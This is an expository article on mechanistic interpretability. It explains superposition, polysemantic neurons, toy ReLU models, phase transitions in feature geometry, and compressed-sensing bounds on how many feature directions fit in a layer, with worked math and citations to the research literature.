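# Toy models and mathematical theory in mechanistic interpretability

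## What puzzle were the small models built to solve?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, step by step, how a trained neural network computes its answers. People design the training procedure, but the trained network's own procedure is encoded in millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. One way to study those numbers is to find the smallest network that still shows the puzzling behavior, explain that network completely, and then try to prove what must hold for bigger ones. This work has focused on two puzzles. Networks seem to keep track of more things than they have places to store them, and some networks memorize their training examples long before they learn the rule behind them.

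### Activations, neurons and directions

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A list of $m$ numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with $m$ dimensions. A neuron is one entry in the list, and so one axis of that space. To get a neuron's value in the next layer, the network multiplies each activation in the current layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers could do no more than one linear map.

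The multiply-and-add step is a dot product. The dot product of the activation vector with a direction of length 1 gives how far the vector reaches along that direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and take two directions at right angles, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), both of length 1. The activation vector reaches 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along the first and −2.4 + 2.4 = 0 along the second. Both neurons are active, but we could equally well describe the layer as holding five units of one thing and none of another. We can't tell from the two activations alone which description matches what the rest of the network uses.

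The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, computes a single number called the loss that measures how wrong the outputs are, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers hold back some examples as test data. A network has memorized if it does well on the training examples but badly on the test data, and generalized if it does well on both.

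### The obstacle: neurons with several meanings

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tie understanding to use: people understand a network when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. The route they describe has three steps, which are to break the network into parts, to form a hypothesis about what each part does, and to test the hypothesis. In its most ambitious form the hope is to read a network as one reads a computer program, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) put it in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. (Two large teams have since turned much of their effort to work with a more direct practical use, Google DeepMind's according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*,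 and Anthropic's according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The small models date mostly from the time of the larger ambition.)

The first difficulty in explaining a neural network is choosing which parts to study. Neurons are the obvious candidates, and sometimes they work. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found many with one clear meaning, such as neurons that detect a curve at a particular angle. But they also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite this neuron as strongly as possible, the images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the neuron was not detecting a look that cats and cars share.

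A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning to a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons, and neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

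This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read a network's weights. A weight connects one neuron to another. Olah and colleagues point out that if each of the two neurons has five meanings, the weight represents 25 connections between meanings, and nobody can inspect them one at a time.

### Features, superposition and interference

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers call the right ones "features". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", but this definition has been hard to make precise. Elhage and colleagues consider three versions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat", and the properties that recur across different networks would have no special standing. The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude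 a chemical structure that a protein-folding network found before any chemist did. The third counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They write with the third in mind but admit that it is slightly circular. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still described a satisfying formal definition as elusive.

Most of the theory adds an assumption about how a layer stores its features. Each feature $i$ has a feature direction $w_i$, a vector in the layer's activation space, and the layer writes the feature's value $f_i$ along it. With $n$ features, the activation vector is the sum

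$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n.$$

This is the linear representation hypothesis. Much evidence supports it for many features, though Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that it fails for other features in some models. A neuron with a single meaning is the special case in which a feature's direction lies along that neuron's axis.

A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is what happens when a layer represents more features than that, so that $n$ is larger than $m$ and some directions overlap. The price is interference. If all the directions have length 1, a reading along the direction of feature $i$ gives

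$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j,$$

which is the true value plus a false signal from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $w_i$.

Three features in a plane show how this can still work. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place three directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero, which recovers all three values exactly. If the first two features are both active with value 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so after the ReLU both features are read at half strength. If all three are active with value 1, the three directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when nothing is active, so no method of reading can tell those two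 inputs apart.

So the arrangement works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the rest, then two given features are both active on only one input in ten thousand, and a network can get those inputs somewhat wrong and still perform well overall. Many properties of text and images are plausibly sparse. For example, most sentences are not about any given person, and most pictures contain no dog.

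The example also shows why counting directions is not enough. A plane contains a thousand different directions, but a layer that stored a thousand features that way would be useless. Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a definition of superposition that also requires that a single decoder (a map that reads feature values back from the activations) can recover every feature to within a stated error. How many features a layer can hold then depends on which decoders the definition allows.

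### Why a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition

Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic. If a layer has more features than neurons, and every feature affects at least one neuron, then some neuron must respond to at least two features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes this point and adds that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

Neurons can look polysemantic even when a layer has as many dimensions as features. In a layer with two neurons and two features, each feature might lie along its own neuron's axis. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees moves them to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's value becomes $0.71f_1 - 0.71f_2$ and the second's becomes $0.71f_1 + 0.71f_2$, so both neurons now respond to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so a reading along (0.71, 0.71) returns $f_1$ without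 interference from $f_2$.

Whether a real layer would end up like this depends on its architecture. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis. Some parts of a network don't have one, such as the residual stream in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The residual stream is a shared running vector to which each layer adds its output. One could rotate this vector and adjust the surrounding weights without changing any of the model's outputs, so one should expect its coordinates to mix features with or without superposition. Mixed coordinates are better evidence of superposition in a layer with a privileged basis, but they are still not conclusive.

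*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons in language models that fire for both senses of a word like "bank". Standard measures attribute this behavior to superposition, but most of these neurons turned out to encode the form of the word regardless of its sense. Only a small remainder looked like separate concepts sharing a neuron. Whether the majority count as polysemantic depends on whether "the word 'bank'" is on the list of features, and nobody has that list for a real language model.

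The best early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, in a case that is hard to explain as a rotation or a confusion of words. In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars and little else. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from other things and then mixed them up again. Olah and colleagues guessed that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The guess was plausible, but it concerned a single circuit, and testing it properly required a network whose features were known in advance. Elhage and colleagues give this as their reason for training toy models, which in this field means very small networks trained on artificial data whose true features the researcher wrote down beforehand. These models did show superposition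 once the features were sparse enough.

### The puzzle of late generalization

The other puzzle came from OpenAI. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables, mostly modulo 97. Modular arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, where 11 + 2 = 1. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data marked 5 as the number after 4. In the most dramatic run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until about 100,000 steps, and reached near-perfect accuracy at around a million. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team first noticed the effect by luck, because someone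 went on vacation and forgot to stop a run. They named this delayed generalization grokking and found it for many operations, including modular addition, which became the standard case for later study. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle. The network had evidently found some structure, but the paper did not identify the algorithm or explain why it took so long to appear.

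### How the small-model work proceeds

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that for a small enough circuit, meaning a few features and the weights between them, statements about its behavior become "questions of mathematical reasoning". Researchers on both puzzles take this approach and work somewhat like mathematicians. They find the smallest case that still shows the effect, use data whose true answer is known, solve the case exactly, prove bounds, and look for counterexamples. The three directions in a plane are a one-line counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently good decoder can always undo interference.

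*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) is an unusually clear example of the method. The researchers had a network with 24 neurons and 3,216 weights that grokked addition modulo 67, and they wanted to know what it had learned and why it had switched from memorizing to generalizing. This was hard to work out directly, so they turned to an easier task. The network received a string of thirty ones and zeros and had to output whether the first three digits contained an odd number of ones. They knew in advance that the right solution must ignore the other 27 digits, so they could watch the switch happen. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and most of the weights on the irrelevant digits shrank smoothly while test accuracy stayed poor. Accuracy improved suddenly when the last of those weights disappeared.

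They then returned to addition, arranged the numbers in a circle by hand, and trained the rest of a five-neuron network around it. The solution had only 20 parameters. When they replaced the ReLU with squaring, they could prove that a solution of this form always gives the right answer. After that, they looked for the same pattern in the original 3,216 weights and found it.

That short project contains three different kinds of result, and they support different conclusions.

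The experiment with ones and zeros is a trained toy model, and it shows what training does in one setting. Pearce and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks on this task and found that the result depended heavily on weight decay. With too little, the network never stopped memorizing. With more it grokked, with more still it generalized straight away, and with too much it learned nothing. Elhage and colleagues are also cautious about their work on superposition, and say it is "very unclear" what carries over from their toy models to real networks.

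A proof covers every network that meets its assumptions. It can establish that some set of weights can perform a task, or that no set of weights could. But training may not find those weights even if they exist, and the assumptions may not fit the network one cares about. The proof for modular addition assumes a squaring activation, while the trained network used ReLUs, for which the construction is only approximately correct. Researchers knew from the theorem what to look for, but they had to inspect the weights to show that the trained network was using the construction.

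That inspection is reverse engineering, which can explain one network very convincingly and still reveal little about another. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that a group at MIT had trained many networks on modular arithmetic and found that about 40% of the networks' algorithms were versions of two that the researchers understood. They had not been able to decipher the rest.

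## When does a small network store more features than it has dimensions?

Elhage and colleagues gave their toy networks a compression task. A network receives a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, compresses it into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then uses those to approximate the original list. Each entry $x_i$ is defined as the value of feature $i$, so the features are unambiguous.

The network has one weight matrix $W$, whose columns are the feature directions $w_1, \dots, w_n$. It compresses by computing $h = Wx$, the sum of feature directions described earlier. It decompresses by taking the dot product of $h$ with each feature direction, adding a constant $b_i$ (the bias) and applying a ReLU:

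$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

For a single feature, this is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big),$$

so each output contains the signal, the interference from other active features, and the bias. Elhage and colleagues call this the ReLU output model. For comparison, they also trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU.

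The training data were synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others, so a small $p$ means sparse features. Features also differ in importance, because a detector for floppy ears matters more to a network that sorts dogs by breed than most other detectors do. The loss is the squared error weighted by importance,

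$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

averaged over the data. Nothing here forces superposition. A network can always give $m$ features a dimension each and drop the rest, by setting their directions to zero and using the bias to output their average value.

### What training produced

In the main runs, $n = 20$, $m = 5$ and $I_i = 0.7^i$, so each feature matters 30% less than the one before it. The linear model kept the five most important features at right angles to one another and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As $p$ fell, it began to store more than five. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in opposite pairs, with one direction the exact negative of the other. The most important features had dimensions of their own for longer, but at the lowest values of $p$ every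 feature was in superposition and the arrangements were more complicated than pairs. Networks with $n = 80$ and $m = 20$ showed essentially the same pattern at a larger scale.

This is easier to visualize with five features and two dimensions. With $p = 1$, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles. With $p = 0.2$, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. With $p = 0.1$, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. There is little doubt about how these networks behave, because researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the paper's main experiments.

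### The smallest cases by hand

The case of two features and one dimension shows why sharing a dimension helps. Shi and colleagues work through it with features that are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With $W = [1, -1]$ and zero biases, the network stores the single number $h = x_1 - x_2$ and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

If only the first feature is active, $h = 1$ and the network outputs (1, 0). If only the second is active, $h = -1$ and it outputs (0, 1). If neither is active, $h = 0$ and it outputs (0, 0). All three outputs are correct. The code fails only when both features are active, because $h$ is also 0 then and the network outputs (0, 0), giving a squared error of 2. This happens with probability $p^2$, so sharing has an expected squared error of $2p^2$. Storing the first feature and always outputting zero for the second has an expected squared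 error of $p$. Sharing therefore has a lower error whenever $p$ is below ½. At $p = 0.05$, the expected error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for dropping a feature.

This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of sharing. As Shi and colleagues note, a network that has dropped a feature can reduce its loss by outputting the feature's average value. The loss from dropping the feature is then $p(1-p)$, and the $[1, -1]$ code has a lower loss only when $p < ⅓$. The ReLU matters much more than this correction, because the best linear decoder for the same code recovers only half of each feature's variance, no matter how small $p$ is.

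Even with three features, the best geometry depends on how often they are active. For 0/1 features in the three directions at 120 degrees described earlier, inputs with two or three active features add $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$ to the average error. The obvious alternative puts two features in an opposite pair and gives the third its own dimension, for an average error of $2p^2$. The triangle is therefore better below $p = ⅓$, and the pair is better above it.

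### Two competing forces

For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues looked at the loss itself. Adapting earlier work on linear networks, they wrote the linear model's loss, up to constants, as

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

The first sum falls when the network represents a feature at full length, a gain called the feature benefit. The second sum is the penalty for interference. In the linear model, interference always cancels any gain from storing more features than the network has dimensions. For two equally important features in one dimension, whose directions are the numbers $a$ and $c$, the loss simplifies to $1 + (1 - a^2 - c^2)^2$. This can never fall below 1, and the network already reaches 1 by storing one feature and dropping the other. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) proves that,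 in a closely related model, the best loss for a linear network is of the same order as the best loss without superposition.

With a ReLU, the loss is harder to write down, but it can be split up by how many features are active:

$$L = (1-p)^n L_0 + p(1-p)^{n-1} L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{n-2} L_2 + \dots + p^n L_n,$$

where $L_k$ collects the losses on inputs with exactly $k$ active features. When $p$ is very small, only $L_0$ and $L_1$ matter much. $L_0$ is the loss when nothing is active, and it just penalizes positive biases. For $L_1$, suppose that the one active feature has value 1. The loss is then

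$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2.$$

The loss with a ReLU has the same two parts as the linear loss, but interference adds nothing to it when the overlap is negative, because the ReLU removes it. A negative bias can also remove the interference from a small positive overlap. The bias weakens the true signal too, which longer feature directions can offset.

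The formula resembles the Thomson problem, a classic puzzle about how electrons on the surface of a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. If all features are equally important, the stored ones have directions of length 1, and the biases are zero, then the feature benefit is fixed. The remaining problem is to spread points over a sphere in $m$ dimensions so that they interfere as little as possible. Unlike electrons, these points repel each other only if they are less than 90 degrees apart.

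A geometric limit explains much of what training produced. In $m$ dimensions, at most $2m$ directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and $m$ opposite pairs reach that limit. So a network can store up to $2m$ features with no positive overlap between any two. The trained networks began to use negative biases beyond that point, where some positive overlap is unavoidable.

The terms from $L_2$ onward also matter, because interference can add up when several features are active. This risk is lower when each feature overlaps with only a few others.

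### Sharp boundaries between strategies

A network can drop a feature, store it in a shared dimension, or give it a dimension of its own, and the change from one outcome to another looked abrupt in the trained networks. To isolate this change, Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied $p$ from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. The result is a map of outcomes, like a physicist's phase diagram for ice, water and steam.

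One can sketch such a map by hand for 0/1 features. If the second feature has importance $I$, dropping it gives a loss of $Ip$, dropping the first gives $p$, and sharing the dimension gives $(1+I)p^2$. Sharing gives the lowest loss when $p$ is below both $I/(1+I)$ and $1/(1+I)$. This threshold is ½ for equally important features and 1/11 when one feature is ten times as important as the other. All three losses vary smoothly, but the best option changes abruptly where the two lowest losses are equal. Elhage and colleagues did the equivalent calculation for their own data, comparing the weights $[1, 0]$, $[0, 1]$ and $[1, -1]$, and the trained networks broadly matched it. Experiments with three features in two dimensions also showed sharp boundaries.

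Their calculation compared only these three candidates and missed a fourth. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper. He found another phase, which he called "confused feature", in which both weights are close to $1/\sqrt{2}$. Each output is then the average of the two features, so the network doesn't distinguish them.

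For two equally important features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, while the $[1, -1]$ code gives $p^2/3$. Averaging has the lower loss once $p$ exceeds 4/7, and when both features are always active its loss is a quarter of the code's. McGrath also showed that some of the boundaries are less sharp than they had seemed. In part of the map, the best weights change smoothly with $p$, which accounts for a blurry region in the trained results. Elsewhere the loss has two separate minima, so training can end at the worse one.

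Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research also noted in the same set of comments that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. The existence of distinct phases therefore seems more robust than the position of any boundary between them.

### Fractions of a dimension

The most surprising results came from networks with $n = 400$ equally important features and $m = 30$ dimensions. A stored feature has a direction of length close to 1 and a dropped one has length close to 0, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly equals the number of stored features. Dividing $m$ by this sum gives the average number of dimensions per stored feature. As the features became sparser, this average stayed at 1 and later at ½ instead of falling smoothly, and it remained at ½ over a wide range of $p$. At ½, the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

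To look at individual features, Elhage and colleagues gave each one a number $D_i$, its dimensionality. If $\hat w_i$ stands for $w_i$ rescaled to length 1, their formula amounts to

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\|w_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The denominator measures how much all the features, including $i$ itself, overlap with the direction of feature $i$. A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$. In an opposite pair, each feature has $D_i = 1/(1+1) = ½$. In a triangle, the other two features each contribute $(-½)^2 = ¼$, so $D_i = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔$.

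When they plotted this number for every feature at every level of sparsity, the points clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

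Several of these shapes are solutions of the Thomson problem. They fit in one, two or three dimensions even though the network has 30. A large network seems to combine small shapes that occupy separate sets of dimensions and don't interfere with one another. The triangular bipyramid, which five charges form on an ordinary sphere, is built the same way. It has a triangle with one point above it and one below. If features formed this shape as a single unit, one would expect a cluster near 3/5 on the plot. The points were instead at ⅔ and ½, because the bipyramid consists of a triangle and an opposite pair at right angles to each other. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah later added that the shapes often come out cleaner when more features compete for space and when training lasts longer.

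Elhage and colleagues also noticed that the dimensionalities of all the features add up to about $m$ when the features are packed efficiently, but they had no explanation for it. Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, supplied one in another of the comments that Elhage and colleagues published. It uses leverage scores, a standard tool of numerical linear algebra. The leverage score of $w_i$ is the largest value that the ratio

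$$\frac{(w_i \cdot u)^2}{\sum_j (w_j \cdot u)^2}$$

can reach for any direction $u$. It measures how far some direction depends on feature $i$ alone, and the leverage scores of all the features always add up to the number of dimensions that the features span, which is at most $m$. If one sets $u = \hat w_i$, the ratio becomes exactly $D_i$. So a feature's dimensionality can never exceed its leverage score, and the dimensionalities can never add up to more than $m$. The two quantities coincide when the feature directions are spread evenly, so that $\sum_j (w_j \cdot u)^2$ is the same for every $u$ of length 1. "Packed efficiently" thus has a precise meaning.

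Mathematicians call such an evenly spread set of vectors a tight frame. Shi and colleagues give the classical result that the squared overlaps among $n$ directions of length 1 add up to at least $n(n-m)/m$, and that only tight frames reach this minimum. A regular pentagon reaches it, with a total of 7.5. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) reports that the learned directions sometimes resemble a stricter kind, the equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount. The triangle and the tetrahedron are small examples.

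### Dimensions as a budget

The same quantity also explains why so many features get either a whole dimension or nothing. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call it capacity. Each feature can receive between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed $m$, and training should allocate capacity where it lowers the loss most. At the optimum, a little more capacity must lower the loss equally for all features that share dimensions, since otherwise moving some from one to another would lower the loss further. A feature stays at 1 if more capacity would still lower the loss by more than this common amount when the feature already has a full dimension, and at 0 if even its first bit of capacity would lower the loss by less.

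Whether any features share then depends on whether capacity has diminishing returns. Scherlis and colleagues answered this exactly for a different toy model, in which the network has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs. The features have mean 0 and variance 1, and feature $i$ has weight $v_i$ in the target. The average loss is

$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i (\|w_i\|^2 - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2,$$

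where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$. Kurtosis is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large. For a normal distribution $\kappa$ is 3, and the two sums then have equal weight, just as in the linear model, where sharing never helps. If $\kappa$ is above 3, interference is relatively cheap and features of middling importance share dimensions. If it is 3 or less, each feature gets all or nothing.

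Sparsity raises the kurtosis. If a feature is nonzero with probability $p$, and its nonzero values have a fixed size and are equally likely to be positive or negative, its kurtosis is $1/p$, which is 20 at $p = 0.05$. At that kurtosis, features in this model share dimensions if their importance is between about 10% and 100% of the level at which a feature gets a full dimension. This explains the effect of sparsity more precisely than the trained networks alone could, although the threshold of 3 is specific to this loss.

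Scherlis and colleagues proved that whenever a network uses its full capacity, its features fall into blocks at right angles to one another. The pairs, triangles and pentagons in the ReLU model are small blocks of this kind. In the quadratic model, however, the features that shared dimensions always formed one large block with much less internal order, so superposition does not always produce such regular shapes.

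### Which arrangement training reaches

Training may also fail to find the best arrangement. Elhage and colleagues saw this in two dimensions, where they needed to train each network several times and keep the best result. They also saw the loss fall in sudden steps as features jumped from one dimensionality to another.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied the steps mathematically. They took the limit in which exactly one feature is active on each input, where the loss can be written as an explicit formula. They proved that, in two dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the loss has no slope and training can stall. The formula also gives the exact direction lengths and biases, which are 1 and 0 for a square, about 1.17 and −0.28 for a pentagon, and about 1.32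 and −0.62 for a hexagon. Longer directions therefore offset more negative biases.

Chen and colleagues compared the polygons using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same behavior. The theory assigns each critical point a complexity, which in simple cases is half the number of parameter directions that affect the loss. With six features in two dimensions, a pentagon leaves one feature unused, so that feature's two weights and its bias are free to vary. A hexagon fixes all three, so its complexity is higher by 3/2 (8.5 against 7), but its loss is lower (0.048 against 0.069).

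Bayesian statistics gives each possible setting of the network's weights a probability based on how well it fits the training examples. The theory predicts that most of this probability shifts from the simpler pentagon to the more accurate hexagon as the number of examples grows. It predicted the switch at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled from this distribution, the switch occurred between 600 and 700.

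Ordinary training partly followed the same pattern. The loss stayed level near the known critical points, then dropped as the estimated complexity rose. But the researchers never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon during training. They conjecture that every jump in training has a Bayesian counterpart. The pentagon shows that some Bayesian jumps don't occur in training, at least in practice, so even a proof that an arrangement is best doesn't tell us that training will reach it.

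### Features that occur together

All of this assumes that features are independent, which real features are not. Elhage and colleagues also tested groups of two or more features that were always active at the same time. When there was enough room, the networks put the features in a group at right angles. With less room they placed them side by side, and with less still they merged two features into one direction that represented their sum. Features that were never active together ended up opposite each other, where their interference does no harm.

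One network had 10 dimensions and 20 features, split into two groups of ten. Each group had its own ten nearly perpendicular directions. If real networks did this, simple linear methods might work on narrow kinds of input, where only one group is active.

Real text has a richer structure than these groups. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same ReLU model on 10,000 features, each recording whether a given word occurs in a Wikipedia passage. The researchers still know every feature, but the correlations come from real language. They found that interference can help. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a positive overlap between the two directions raises the reading of "Christmas" when that word is more likely to be present.

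The word "Beatles" is the clearest example. When it was the only active feature, the network barely reproduced it. In passages where it appeared with words that often accompany it, such as the band members' surnames, the network recovered more than half of its variance. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the reconstruction was better with the other words present than without them. The ReLU and a negative bias still helped by suppressing "Beatles" when similar words appeared without it.

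The underlying mathematics is principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most. If $n$ correlated features vary along only $m$ directions or fewer, a linear network with $m$ dimensions can reconstruct them all perfectly, even though their feature directions overlap. This solution also uses smaller weights, because the squared lengths of the feature directions add up to $m$, compared with roughly $n$ when the network stores each feature at full length and filters out the interference. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, should therefore favor it, and so should a very small $m$. Prieto and colleagues observed both effects.

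Both mechanisms can operate in one network. With $m = 800$, a linear decoder could recover more than half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. The names of the months formed a circle that matched how often they occur together, and words with related meanings formed clusters. Language models show similar circles and clusters, which the older theory of evenly spread directions doesn't explain. Correlation can't explain every circle, because networks trained on modular addition also develop them and their inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues attribute those circles to the network's use of sine and cosine values in its calculation.

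### What Elhage and colleagues expected to generalize

The ReLU output model has no neurons in the usual sense, because its middle layer is linear and can be rotated freely. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU in the middle layer. When features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As features became sparser, polysemantic neurons appeared, often alongside neurons that still represented a single feature, as in real image classifiers. The networks gained nothing from the extra ReLU and tended to bypass it, so the researchers moved on to a task that requires one, computing absolute values.

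Superposition may also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. When directions overlap, a change to one feature disturbs the reading of others, which offers an obvious way to construct such inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that the toy networks' vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, but they hesitated to say how much this explains in practice, since there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve it.

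Toy Models of Superposition suggests that superposition, and the mixture of neurons with one and several meanings, would probably carry over to real networks. In InceptionV1, for instance, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, where features are plausibly rarer. The paper expresses much less confidence about the shapes and the sudden jumps in training, and says that some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true". The large block in the quadratic model and the clusters in the Wikipedia experiment suggest that this caution was justified.

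Testing the toy model directly against real networks would be difficult because its predictions depend on how important and how sparse each feature is. Elhage and colleagues listed how to estimate both quantities in real networks as an open question.

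## What do compressed sensing and sparse coding prove about reading features back?

The networks in the previous section found their arrangements by training. Mathematicians studied what the best possible arrangement could achieve long before anyone applied the problem to neural networks. Suppose a list of $n$ numbers is almost all zeros, and we keep only $m$ weighted sums of them. Compressed sensing studies how large $m$ must be for us to recover the list when we know the weights. Sparse coding, or dictionary learning, studies the same problem when we also have to learn the weights from data. Both fields have theorems that are relevant to superposition, but a trained network may not satisfy their assumptions.

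### How many directions fit

If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit in $m$ dimensions grows exponentially with $m$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a short proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Each direction has $m$ entries, each set to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ by a coin flip, so it has length 1. The dot product of two such directions is an average of $m$ random signs, which is rarely far from zero. By a standard inequality, the chance that it exceeds $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. Among $n$ directions there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is below $n^2 e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. Once $m$ reaches $4\ln n/\mu^2$, this chance is less than 1, so some choice of signs keeps every dot product within $\mu$ of zero.

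If directions can overlap by at most 0.1, meaning the angles between them are within six degrees of a right angle, the argument shows that 10,000 directions fit into about 3,700 dimensions and a million fit into about 5,500. The general result behind this, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, is that any $n$ points fit into a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n$ with only slight changes to the distances between them.

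The lemma guarantees that such directions exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, the network put related words close together because the overlap helped.

Small overlaps also add up. The previous section gave the minimum for the squared overlaps among $n$ directions of length 1, which is $n(n-m)/m$. Shi and colleagues include a short proof. Put all the dot products into an $n \times n$ table, $G = W^\top W$. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of $G$ add up to $n$. Since $W$ has only $m$ rows, at most $m$ of these eigenvalues are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each equals $n/m$. That sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries of $G$, so

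$$n + \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; m\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{n^2}{m}.$$

Subtracting the $n$ on the left gives the bound. For a pentagon, it is $5 \times 3/2 = 7.5$. Each direction is 72 degrees from two of the others and 144 degrees from the other two, with squared overlaps of about 0.095 and 0.655. These four squared overlaps add up to 1.5 per direction, or 7.5 for all five, which matches the bound.

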